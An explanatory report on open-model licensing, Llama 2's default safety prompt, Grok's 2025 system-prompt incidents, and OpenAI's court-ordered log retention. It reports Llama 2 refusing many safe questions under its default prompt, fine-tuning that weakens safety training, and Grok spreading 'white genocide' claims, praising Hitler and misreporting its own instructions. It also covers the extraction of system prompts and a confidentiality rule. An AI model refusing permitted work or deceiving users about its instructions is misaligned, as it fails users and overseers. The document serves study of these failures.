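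Courts have been willing to enforce license conditions for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 American case that treated the terms of an open-source license as enforceable copyright conditions, and a 2024 French judgment that awarded substantial damages for violating another open-source license. Both cases concerned human-written code, which copyright protects.

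Chae and colleagues note that copyright requires human authorship and that model weights, which come out of an automated training process, are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the matter. If copyright does not cover the weights, people need no copyright license to copy them, and the restrictions can bind them only as a contract, which requires their agreement. American courts have been skeptical of terms that a website links to without making sure visitors know about them. Someone who gets the weights from a third party may not have agreed to any terms.

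A separate use policy is weaker still when the license is permissive. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, sets conditions for redistribution, and does not require anyone to accept further terms. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for a policy that forbids particular uses. They propose a modified Apache license with the policy attached, as part of a wider reform of model documentation. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, would reject such a license because its definition prohibits discrimination between fields of use.

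Even a valid restriction is of little use if nobody can detect violations. McDuff and colleagues, who favor these licenses, say tools for checking compliance are "severely lacking". Software scanners may detect that a program includes a certain model, but they usually can't detect what people do with it. Someone who runs a model on a private computer to write harassing messages leaves no record with the provider. Researchers have proposed identifying models by "fingerprints" in their behavior or adding software-readable marks to their outputs. Tracing a model would still not establish that a particular use broke the license. Small developers also have few resources to look for violations.

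License terms are therefore likely to work better against large companies than against anonymous misuse. A cloud platform that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find the platform by reading marketplace listings. The platform also has assets to protect and lawyers to advise it. Llama's threshold likewise applies to companies that Meta could easily name. A fraudster or harasser has good reason to hide and may not care what the license forbids. Chae and colleagues argue that use policies can still shape what developers regard as acceptable, and that hosting sites can remove models that violate those policies. Both are plausible, but neither depends on the license being enforceable in court.

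### Recording agreement at the download

Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing center CSCS, handles user agreement differently. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, whose weights carry the Apache 2.0 license. Before downloading them from Hugging Face, users must pass a gate that records their agreement to an acceptable use policy. The developers can also use the gate to send users updates, which open-weight providers often have no direct way to do.

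Publishers on Hugging Face can turn on a setting called a download gate for their models. Many gates require only a username and email address, while others require users to give more information or accept specific conditions. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, compared with almost none up to 2022.

Unlike a linked policy, the Apertus gate gives the developers a record that a particular person agreed. But it covers only the people who pass through it. Apache 2.0 allows them to publish an ungated copy elsewhere, which others could download without seeing the policy. It is also uncertain whether a policy that forbids some uses can take back rights that Apache 2.0 has granted. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their arrangement is legally sufficient, and they also rely on other safeguards, including safety training and evaluations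 by outside groups before release.

### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the wording of a license also affects what a provider has to document. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53(2) exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and people who modify a model can also have duties.

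Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a license qualifies only if people are free to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A license fails if it limits the model to research or noncommercial purposes, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. Providers may ask for credit and include narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a serious risk to safety or fundamental rights.

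By these criteria, Llama 4 fails because of the 700 million threshold, even though the clause affects very few companies. Kimi K3 fails because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 have licenses that qualify, although either model would lose the exemption if it posed systemic risk. It is less clear whether Kimi K2's license qualifies. It adds only a credit requirement to the MIT license, which the Commission allows, but the requirement applies only to products above a certain size. The older Gemma terms are also doubtful, because their ban on sexual chatbots is hard to justify as a narrow protection against serious risks.

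A more permissive license can reduce the information that a provider must supply. When a provider replaces custom terms with Apache 2.0, companies that build on the model gain rights to use it but may lose a legal right to documentation about it, leaving them dependent on what the provider chooses to publish. The Apertus developers released a summary of their training data and, voluntarily, a document based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

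## The system prompt shipped with Llama 2

Meta published the chat versions of Llama 2 in July 2023 with a cautious default prompt of 79 words. It withdrew the prompt the following month, but copies stayed in other people's software.

### How a default prompt reaches the model

A language model continues text. To hold a conversation, it needs a chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single text with markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation lists three common roles: the user, the assistant (the model itself) and the system, whose message is the system prompt.

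The markers must match those in the model's training data, and they differ even between models trained from the same base model. A mismatch causes no error message, but according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), it makes the model perform much worse, and the cause is hard to find. Developers therefore have good reason to copy a provider's format exactly, and Llama 2's format came with a system prompt.

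Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the order in which Llama 2 reads the pieces:

| Without a system prompt | With the default prompt |
|---|---|
| Marker that starts the text | Marker that starts the text |
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Marker that opens the user's turn |
| | Marker that opens the system prompt |
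| | Meta's 79 words |
| | Marker that closes the system prompt |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | "How do I kill a Python process?" |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | Marker that closes the user's turn |

The 79-word system prompt describes the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and instructs it to be as helpful as possible "while being safe". It forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content, among other things, and calls for unbiased, positive answers. Its last two sentences instruct the model to point out questions that make no sense and not to give false information. The user typed only seven words and may not know that the model also received this prompt.

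A later template from Xenova, in *Add default chat template to tokenizer_config.json*, a proposal by a Hugging Face employee, shows how software decides whether to insert the prompt:

1. If the conversation starts with a system message, the template uses that message.
2. If it does not, and a setting for the default prompt is on, the template inserts Meta's words. It skips this step if the first message already contains the system marker.
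3. Otherwise the model gets no system prompt.

When the setting is on, developers who want no system prompt and developers who have never thought about one both get Meta's system prompt, because they send the same input.

### Why Meta removed the default

Users noticed the refusals quickly. One participant in *Chat prompt format?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, found that the model refused on the slightest pretext. Deleting the prompt's sentences about safety and bias helped, though the model still objected a little before answering a safer version of the question. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, called Meta's reported false-refusal rate of 0.05% clearly wrong.

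*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. The researchers put these to the largest Llama 2 chat model and classified the answers by hand. With Meta's prompt, the model fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. The default doubled the share of safe questions that the model refused at least in part, from 29.6% to 59.6%. Because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger refusals, these rates do not apply to everyday use and cannot show whether 0.05% was right for ordinary requests.

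In a README notice in its *Llama 2* code repository, which survives in a copy on GitHub, Meta said that it had received feedback from the community and wanted to reduce false refusals. It gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as one cause. Meta recommended removing the system prompt as the default based on "evaluation and analysis", but gave no figures. Pull request #626 made this change and kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) dates the update to August 2023. Röttger and colleagues say that Meta was responding to an early version of their paper and to other criticism.

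Lyu and colleagues describe the change as trading safety for helpfulness. The trade seems to have been worthwhile for the original model. Röttger and colleagues also asked 200 unsafe questions, and the model fully answered none of them with or without the prompt, though partial refusals rose from one to five without it. On a harder set of 400 harmful requests, Lyu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave very harmful answers to 2.75% without the prompt and to none with it. Removing the prompt also raised that model's score on a test of grade-school math from 6.5% to 20.3%.

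The prompt added little protection, perhaps partly because Meta had already trained its contents into the model. In a step called context distillation, Meta had the model write safe answers with a safety prompt in place, then trained it on those answers with the prompt removed. This training could also explain why the model still refused many safe questions after the default prompt was removed.

The removal did leave a gap in the documentation. Lyu and colleagues note that Meta ran all the chat model evaluations in its technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), with the safety prompt. From August 2023, developers who used Meta's default code were running a configuration that those results did not cover. In the paper, Meta had told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying an application, but a developer who relied on Meta's results had no obvious reason to rerun the evaluations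 after a code update.

Other providers chose different defaults. MosaicML's MPT chat models inserted a short prompt asking for helpful and honest answers unless the developer replaced it. Mistral offered a safety prompt that developers could turn on with one setting. Mistral's prompt made a much larger difference than Meta's. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 23.5% of unsafe questions without the prompt and 87.5% with it. Full refusals of safe questions also rose, from 0.8% to 9.6%. A safety prompt matters more in a model with less safety training, where it can be the main safeguard.

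### Copies in other software

Meta's code change did not reach programs that had their own copy of the prompt. Hugging Face's transformers library at first stored one chat format for all models with the Llama architecture, including those trained by other developers. In October 2023, Hugging Face introduced templates for individual models but kept the shared ones for models without their own. It warned that this fallback was fragile and could cause unnoticed errors.

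The library eventually made Meta's prompt a setting that was off by default, though individual models could still set it differently. Automated proposals from Xenova copied the shared template into the models' own files, keeping each model's existing setting. Xenova's proposal for one model shows the setting on, while in another it was off, so the template contained all 79 words of the prompt behind a condition that could never be true. Hugging Face later retired the shared templates, and Rocketknight1's *Add chat template now that we're deprecating default templates* copied the same inactive prompt into an older Llama model.

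Elsewhere, people kept the prompt, changed it or lost it:

- The instructions for one Llama 2 model on Hugging Face already contained Meta's prompt when clayp, in *Update the prompt template*, proposed changing their format to match Meta's.
- One web application kept most of the prompt but left out the sentence forbidding harmful content.
- A developer running a Mistral model found that a library had inserted a variant of the Llama prompt, and could not see how to remove it.
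- Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, sends the user's words to an imported model exactly as typed unless the person who packages the model adds a template. The model then gets neither the prompt nor the markers it needs for chat.

The same weights could therefore behave differently in different programs. In the forum thread *meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf weird responses*, a user asked why Llama 2 answered differently on a local machine than through Hugging Face's hosted service. A reply suggested the default-prompt setting might be responsible, though the thread does not establish this. A report that "Llama 2 refuses this question" means little unless it also gives the software, its version and the system prompt.

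### Defaults in later Llama models

Meta's template for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, inserts two dates even if the developer supplies a system prompt. One is the end of the model's training data, December 2023. The other is the current date, which is set to July 26, 2024 unless the software passes in a different one. Developers complained about this default. Although it doesn't concern what the model should refuse, anyone who overlooks it in 2026 is giving the model a date more than two years old, which could affect answers about ages or deadlines.

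Defaults can also change how a model uses other software. In *update the default system prompt for 3.2/3.3 models*, ehhuang, a developer of Meta's Llama Stack toolkit, replaced a prompt that led models to call outside tools too often. In a test with the old prompt, the model got 4 of 20 questions right and made five tool calls on 11 of them. The test was too small to measure the effect well, and the developer presented the new prompt as an improvement that would need more work.

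By Llama 4, Meta was recommending a system prompt for the opposite purpose. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's documentation, says that a good prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. Its suggested text describes a friendly conversationalist who can tell when someone only wants to chat or vent. Meta calls it a basic template for developers to customize. The chat template for one of Meta's vision models includes a system prompt only if the user supplies one, pcuenq explains in *Update chat template*.

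### The prompt during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. Lyu and colleagues tested whether the system prompt affects how much safety is lost. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model on grade-school math problems, separately with each of five prompt templates, then tested each resulting model with all five. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points. To measure safety, they gave each model the 400 harmful requests mentioned above and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, counting only answers rated 5 as failures.

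The table gives the results for two of the templates, which differ only in whether they include Meta's original prompt.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Prompt during use | Math problems solved | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | None | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Meta's | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| None | None | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Meta's | Meta's | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Meta's | None | 31.6% | 6.8% |
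| None | Meta's | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Developers normally used the same template during fine-tuning and afterward, and the providers' own fine-tuning code usually did too. With Meta's prompt in both stages, the model ended up less safe than with no prompt. It was safest when fine-tuned without the prompt and then used with it, though this lowered its math score by about three percentage points.

The pattern held for two other models, though not equally well. Adding the prompt only after fine-tuning, rather than using it in both stages, cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 27% to 4.5% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 48% to 19% for a Mistral model. Putting examples of refusals in the training data also helped, but less so with unfamiliar requests. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 requests that began like a math problem and ended by asking for something harmful. With refusal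 examples in the training data, 12% of these requests succeeded when Meta's prompt was used in both stages, compared with 4% when it was left out of fine-tuning.

Lyu and colleagues do not know why this works. In slides about the study, they suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite the model's behavior under the template used for fine-tuning, while its new math skills carry over to another template, where it still follows the safety instructions. All three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. For Llama 2, however, the results mean that neither of Meta's defaults suited developers who fine-tuned, because the first put the prompt in both stages if they left it alone and the second put it in neither.

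### What a provider cannot keep in place

Whoever runs a model with downloadable weights has final control over its prompt. In Ollama, one line in a model's configuration file sets the system message; the documentation's example makes a Llama model respond as Mario from the video games. Operators of vLLM, which serves models to many users, can replace the whole chat template with one option at startup, as a reply in *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?* explains.

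People also use this freedom to repair providers' mistakes. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers a replacement for the official templates of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 models. Its publisher says the official templates waste tokens and cause agents to stall. Installing the replacement takes one file. A template that removes a safety prompt would be just as easy to install, so Meta could not have kept its 79-word prompt in front of every message to Llama 2.

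## The system prompt behind Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built into the social network X. Because xAI runs Grok itself, users cannot delete its system prompt as they could Llama 2's. Between February and July 2025, xAI traced three public failures to instructions given to Grok. It began publishing Grok's system prompts after the second failure. That summer, American and European rules began to treat a model's system prompt as evidence of how it behaves.

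### Three failures in 2025

In February 2025, users on X reported that Grok 3's search instructions contained an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and said that an employee had made the change believing it would help. Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values", and xAI reversed it. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and had not sought approval. Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. This openness probably allowed users to catch the edit.

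The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For several hours, the Grok account that replies to posts on X brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples that include questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match, and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC got similar replies when it tested Grok. When CNBC asked whether Grok had instructions to promote the idea, Grok answered no. After xAI gave its explanation, Grok's replies blamed a rogue employee. Neither answer is good evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible story about its own prompt without any information about who edited it.

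VentureBeat reprinted the statement that xAI posted the next day. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorized change that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", and had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
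- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person, publish the text of the edit, or explain how the review had failed. The prompts it put on GitHub contained mostly technical instructions and no sign of political influence, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted. But xAI had already removed the offending instruction by then, so the published files could neither confirm nor contradict its account. The company had also blamed an employee acting without approval in February, and whatever it changed after that did not prevent a second unapproved edit.

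On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", although users had not asked for some of the Nazi references. A few days later, xAI gave a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. The company said it had updated code that feeds into the Grok bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which brought back retired instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

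xAI then removed or changed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behavior. It identified three:

1. Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending politically correct people.
2. Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer.
3. Grok should "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and repeat hate speech from earlier posts in a thread. *Who Controls the Conversation?* attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes", but xAI had used that description for the May edit and blamed its own software update in July. An outside expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also thought changes to Grok had encouraged the toxic replies, but considered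 such failures a chronic problem with chatbots based on machine learning. The instructions may therefore have triggered behavior the model had already learned.

### What xAI published and what it left out

At first, xAI published changes to the prompt in the GitHub repository. *Who Controls the Conversation?* reproduces several from July 2025. On July 9, xAI deleted an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later, it added a similar one. On July 15, it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

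The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, checked that November whether eight AI companies published their system prompts. Its *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI inserts for API customers. Anthropic was the only other one of the eight to publish prompts for its leading systems.

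The updates then seem to have stopped. xAI's GitHub page lists the prompt repository as last updated on November 18, 2025, while other repositories there were updated as late as September 10, 2026. The public copies probably went out of date, since xAI had changed the prompts at least three times in one week in July 2025 and is unlikely to have then left them unchanged for ten months. A visitor in September 2026 could easily have mistaken the old text for Grok's current instructions.

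Others had apparently stopped counting xAI among the companies that publish prompts. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing both its prompts and a description of how its models should behave, but found no detailed description of intended model behavior from xAI.

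The repository was incomplete even while xAI was updating it. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) points out that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, appears nowhere in the repository's history. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically with each deployment. Automation would have to copy the text that actually reached the model, because the old instructions in July entered through another part of the software and a perfect copy of the main prompt file might still have missed them.

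Grok's website also accidentally exposed prompts for a romantic companion, a therapist and a character meant to convince users of conspiracy theories, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The Future of Life Institute's list of published prompts includes none of these personas. The evidence about Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version at the time, is less clear. A user reported that it refused to reveal its prompt, but Willison later added that a display error might explain this. Another user got it to produce a prompt, but it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

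Anthropic's disclosure also has gaps. Since August 2024, it has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and has committed to logging changes, but these prompts do not apply to API customers. The Future of Life Institute notes that they also leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. Even so, outsiders can compare versions and find changes that the current prompt alone would not reveal. *Who Controls the Conversation?* describes how the instructions on creative writing went within months from allowing some sexual or violent content to prohibiting graphic content of either kind.

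### How prompts entered official rules

*Prompt Governance?* found eight government documents that deal with system prompts, and examined the American and European rules in detail.

| | US federal purchasing rules | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Role of the prompt | Optional evidence of neutrality | Part of a description of how the model should behave |
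| Who receives it | The purchasing agency | Model evaluators |
| What is missing | Tests of the prompt's effects; a history of changes | A history of changes; retesting after an edit; coverage of prompts added by other companies |

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs. A vendor can demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

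The neutrality principle has an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. A company could argue that a partisan instruction falls under this exception if the prompt containing it is public. On that reading, publishing the prompt would make the instruction permissible without making the answers more neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, turned the order into guidance in December 2025. Its memorandum requires vendors to provide at least the standard documents that describe a model, system or dataset. These rarely include the system prompt. Agencies may request more information on training, evaluations, controls that an organization adds to the model, and changes by third parties. The memorandum mentions prompts under all of these headings except evaluations. It thus accounts for the possibility that several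 companies add instructions to the same model, but it does not clearly require anyone to test what those instructions do, and it does not require anyone to document how they change.

Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 10, 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.1 of its safety and security chapter, a provider's report on each model must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritize conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The teams that evaluate the model should also receive this material, which lets them compare the stated intentions with what the model does.

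xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code at all, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI's signature therefore commits it to giving evaluators Grok's prompt, whether or not it maintains the public repository. But the code does not require version histories, or a new evaluation when the prompt changes.

Those omissions would have mattered in the Grok incidents. If evaluators had received Grok's prompt on May 13, 2025, and found nothing wrong with it, their copy would have been outdated by the next morning, and the code would not have required anyone to test Grok again. A log of approved changes might not have recorded the edit, since the person who made it had bypassed the approval process. Detecting the edit would have required a record of the text sent to the model, or continuous tests of the model's answers.

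Some of the missing elements appear in other governments' documents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is testing language models for evaluating procurement applications and plans formal change controls for the models' prompts. Draft guidance from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect whether a model discloses data or blocks harmless content. The UK's ethics framework for public-sector AI recommends documenting system prompts and making sure operators understand how the system behaves in different situations.

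### Whether reading a prompt reveals behavior

Reading the prompt was enough to expose the February edit, because an instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump shows what its author wanted, whether or not the model always obeyed. The text of the May edit would presumably have been just as revealing. In July, however, xAI's engineers had all the instructions and still had to run experiments to find the harmful lines. An outsider who read that Grok should be engaging and match the tone of a post would hardly have predicted that it would praise Hitler.

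The following week, xAI found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on a topic when users asked for its opinion. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but had been made by xAI, so it looked for the company's views. xAI did not blame any line of the prompt, but Fortune (2025) quotes its statement that it had "tweaked the prompts" in response and shared the details on GitHub.

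Another problem arose when users asked for Grok's surname. The model has none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for them. It later extended the instruction to apply even when a user asked for a search (Willison, 2025), which suggests that the first version had not been enough. Anyone reading the original prompt would have had little reason to expect either problem.

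Research on system prompts gives conflicting answers about how well they control behavior. *Prompt Governance?* started with 923 records from a database of academic literature and selected 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. Its researchers extracted what each paper claimed that prompts could achieve, then sorted the claims by goal and by whether they were favorable or critical. This produced eight kinds of goal. Six concern the AI system:

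- alignment with the values of the people involved
- accessible control, including for people without technical skills
- adaptation to particular uses
- performance
- stable behavior
- security

The other two concern the prompts themselves, namely how to write and maintain them and how to audit them.

The evidence was mixed for every goal. On alignment, some papers found that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe outputs, while others found that models remained unsafe despite explicit instructions. On stability, some found that ranking instructions by priority made behavior more consistent, but in other tests models followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. Assigning the model a role, one of the most common techniques, helped in some studies but had effects that "might largely be random" in another.

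The review collected claims but did not combine measurements, so it cannot show how often prompts work or how large their effects are. Many of the contradictions may come from differences between the models and tasks, but regulators would still need to know which findings apply to the model they are regulating. *Prompt Governance?* warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a company submits a carefully worded prompt that satisfies the rules while the model's behavior remains unverified.

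Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, measured one such effect in six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 50 groups of people, defined by categories such as ethnicity, religion, political opinion and health. They told the model, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that its user belonged to one of these groups, then had it write 200 words about each of the 50. A separate program scored how negative each response was.

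The researchers wanted to know how much the description of a group depended on who was asking. For each described group *j*, they took the highest and lowest negativity scores across all audiences *i*:

*B<sub>j</sub>* = max<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>* − min<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>*

For example, if descriptions of centrists scored highest for one audience, at 0.7, and lowest for another, at 0.2, the range would be 0.5. Neumann and colleagues averaged these ranges over all 50 groups. They then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive result means descriptions varied more when the user's identity was in the system prompt.

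| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand" when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same identity.

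In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases in each of 40 scenarios about allocating resources, such as organs for transplant. Mentioning the user's group changed the rankings, even though the group had no bearing on the cases. In five of the six models, an explicit statement of identity moved the rankings further from the baseline when it was in the system prompt, but the difference between the two placements was fairly small.

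Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to the position of the information, but the wording differed too. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user message only stated the identity. That instruction could account for much of the effect, including the hostile description of centrists, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position. It does show that the same system prompt can have very different effects in different models. Responses to the system prompt and the user message were almost the same in GPT-4o mini but very different in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently, which is another reason to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

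### The case for keeping prompts secret

Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct their models not to reveal them. Microsoft's suggested prompt for developers on its Azure service, for example, tells the model to decline requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Companies keep prompts secret partly because the text may contain valuable work that competitors could copy. It may also include configuration details or descriptions of user roles that would help an attacker, and someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule may find it easier to evade.

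The main reply is that secrecy does not work very well. The studies in *Prompt Governance?* report consistently high success in extracting prompts, even against filters, although some found that defensive instructions gave strong protection. Large collections of prompts also circulate publicly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* assembled 1,309 prompts, only 32 of which came from official channels. Most of the others were instructions for custom chatbots, but some were prompts that people had extracted from commercial products. A determined attacker can often obtain a prompt, or something close to it, but ordinary users have no reliable way to check whether a leaked version is genuine.

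The security argument is also stronger for some parts of a prompt than for others. Details of internal tools could help an attacker break into a system. An instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk would be of little use to an attacker, but it matters a great deal to someone asking Grok about Musk. Companies could withhold details of their tools and publish instructions that shape answers. They could also show the full prompt only to evaluators, as the EU code envisages, but users would then have to trust those evaluators to notice a problem.

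*Who Controls the Conversation?* also surveyed 109 people about what they wanted to know. Of these, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives medical or financial advice. Most respondents also accepted security risks (73%) and misuse (57%) as valid concerns about disclosure. They agreed less on what form disclosure should take. The complete prompt was the most popular option at 27%, ahead of a summary at 23%.

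The sample was small and unusually well informed, since only 12% had not known that system prompts existed. Stating a preference in a survey also takes less effort than reading a prompt, so the results do not show how many people would read a published one. But about 55% wanted information when a system is updated, which neither the American rules nor the EU code requires providers to give users.

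## OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule and the order to preserve chat logs

Detecting an unapproved prompt edit like those at xAI requires a record of the text that reached the model. Providers keep such records, called logs, but delete many of them after a set period. In early 2025, OpenAI erased ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after users deleted them. That May, a federal court ordered the company to stop erasing such data because news publishers suing OpenAI wanted it as possible evidence. Whether the order covered a conversation depended mainly on which OpenAI product the person had used.

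### What OpenAI kept and for how long

A conversation log contains the user's prompts, the model's outputs, and details such as the date. A chatbot needs some of this data to show or continue old conversations. Providers also use logs to trace faults and look for misuse. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), a filing by The New York Times and the other publishers, an OpenAI lawyer told the court that for 30 days the company keeps even material marked for deletion "so that we can go back".

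OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains the retention rules for each product and which products the order affected.

| Product | Normal retention | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | The same, with each employee in control | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrator decides; deleted chats go within 30 days | No |
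| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Yes |
| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | None | Nothing to preserve |

OpenAI also deleted temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history, within 30 days. Unlike with ordinary chats, users did not have to remember to delete them, but OpenAI still had a copy for up to a month.

Under ZDR, OpenAI processes the prompt and returns the answer without logging either. It also doesn't store the conversation's state, so the customer's software has to resend any earlier messages with each request. ZDR was available to business customers that had signed a contract amendment, but not to people using ChatGPT at home.

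The way OpenAI stored chat logs also affected how easily it could search them. It kept recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deleted or compressed them for long-term storage. After compression, only a few details, such as the creation date, remained searchable. To find every chat that mentioned The New York Times, OpenAI would have had to decompress billions of conversations.

### How deleted chats became possible evidence

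The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. It alleged that they had copied millions of articles to train models, and that ChatGPT reproduced some of those articles for users. Users' conversations were relevant to the second claim because they would show how often ChatGPT did this.

The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 about OpenAI's duty to preserve its models' outputs. A company being sued normally has to suspend routine deletion of relevant documents, but OpenAI kept deleting chats under its usual rules. The publishers said they found out in November 2024, while OpenAI said it had described its practices in a February 2024 letter to the Times's lawyers.

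In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order wholesale preservation. But she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. She also asked for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

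The publishers renewed their request in May with figures on the volume of deletions. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI had still not indicated whether it would preserve the data without a court order.

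OpenAI (2025) asked the judge the next day to reconsider. It argued that it had already kept tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could review, and that the publishers had not shown these were unrepresentative. It also said the order prevented it from honoring a person's request to delete a chat about a relative's illness or immigration status.

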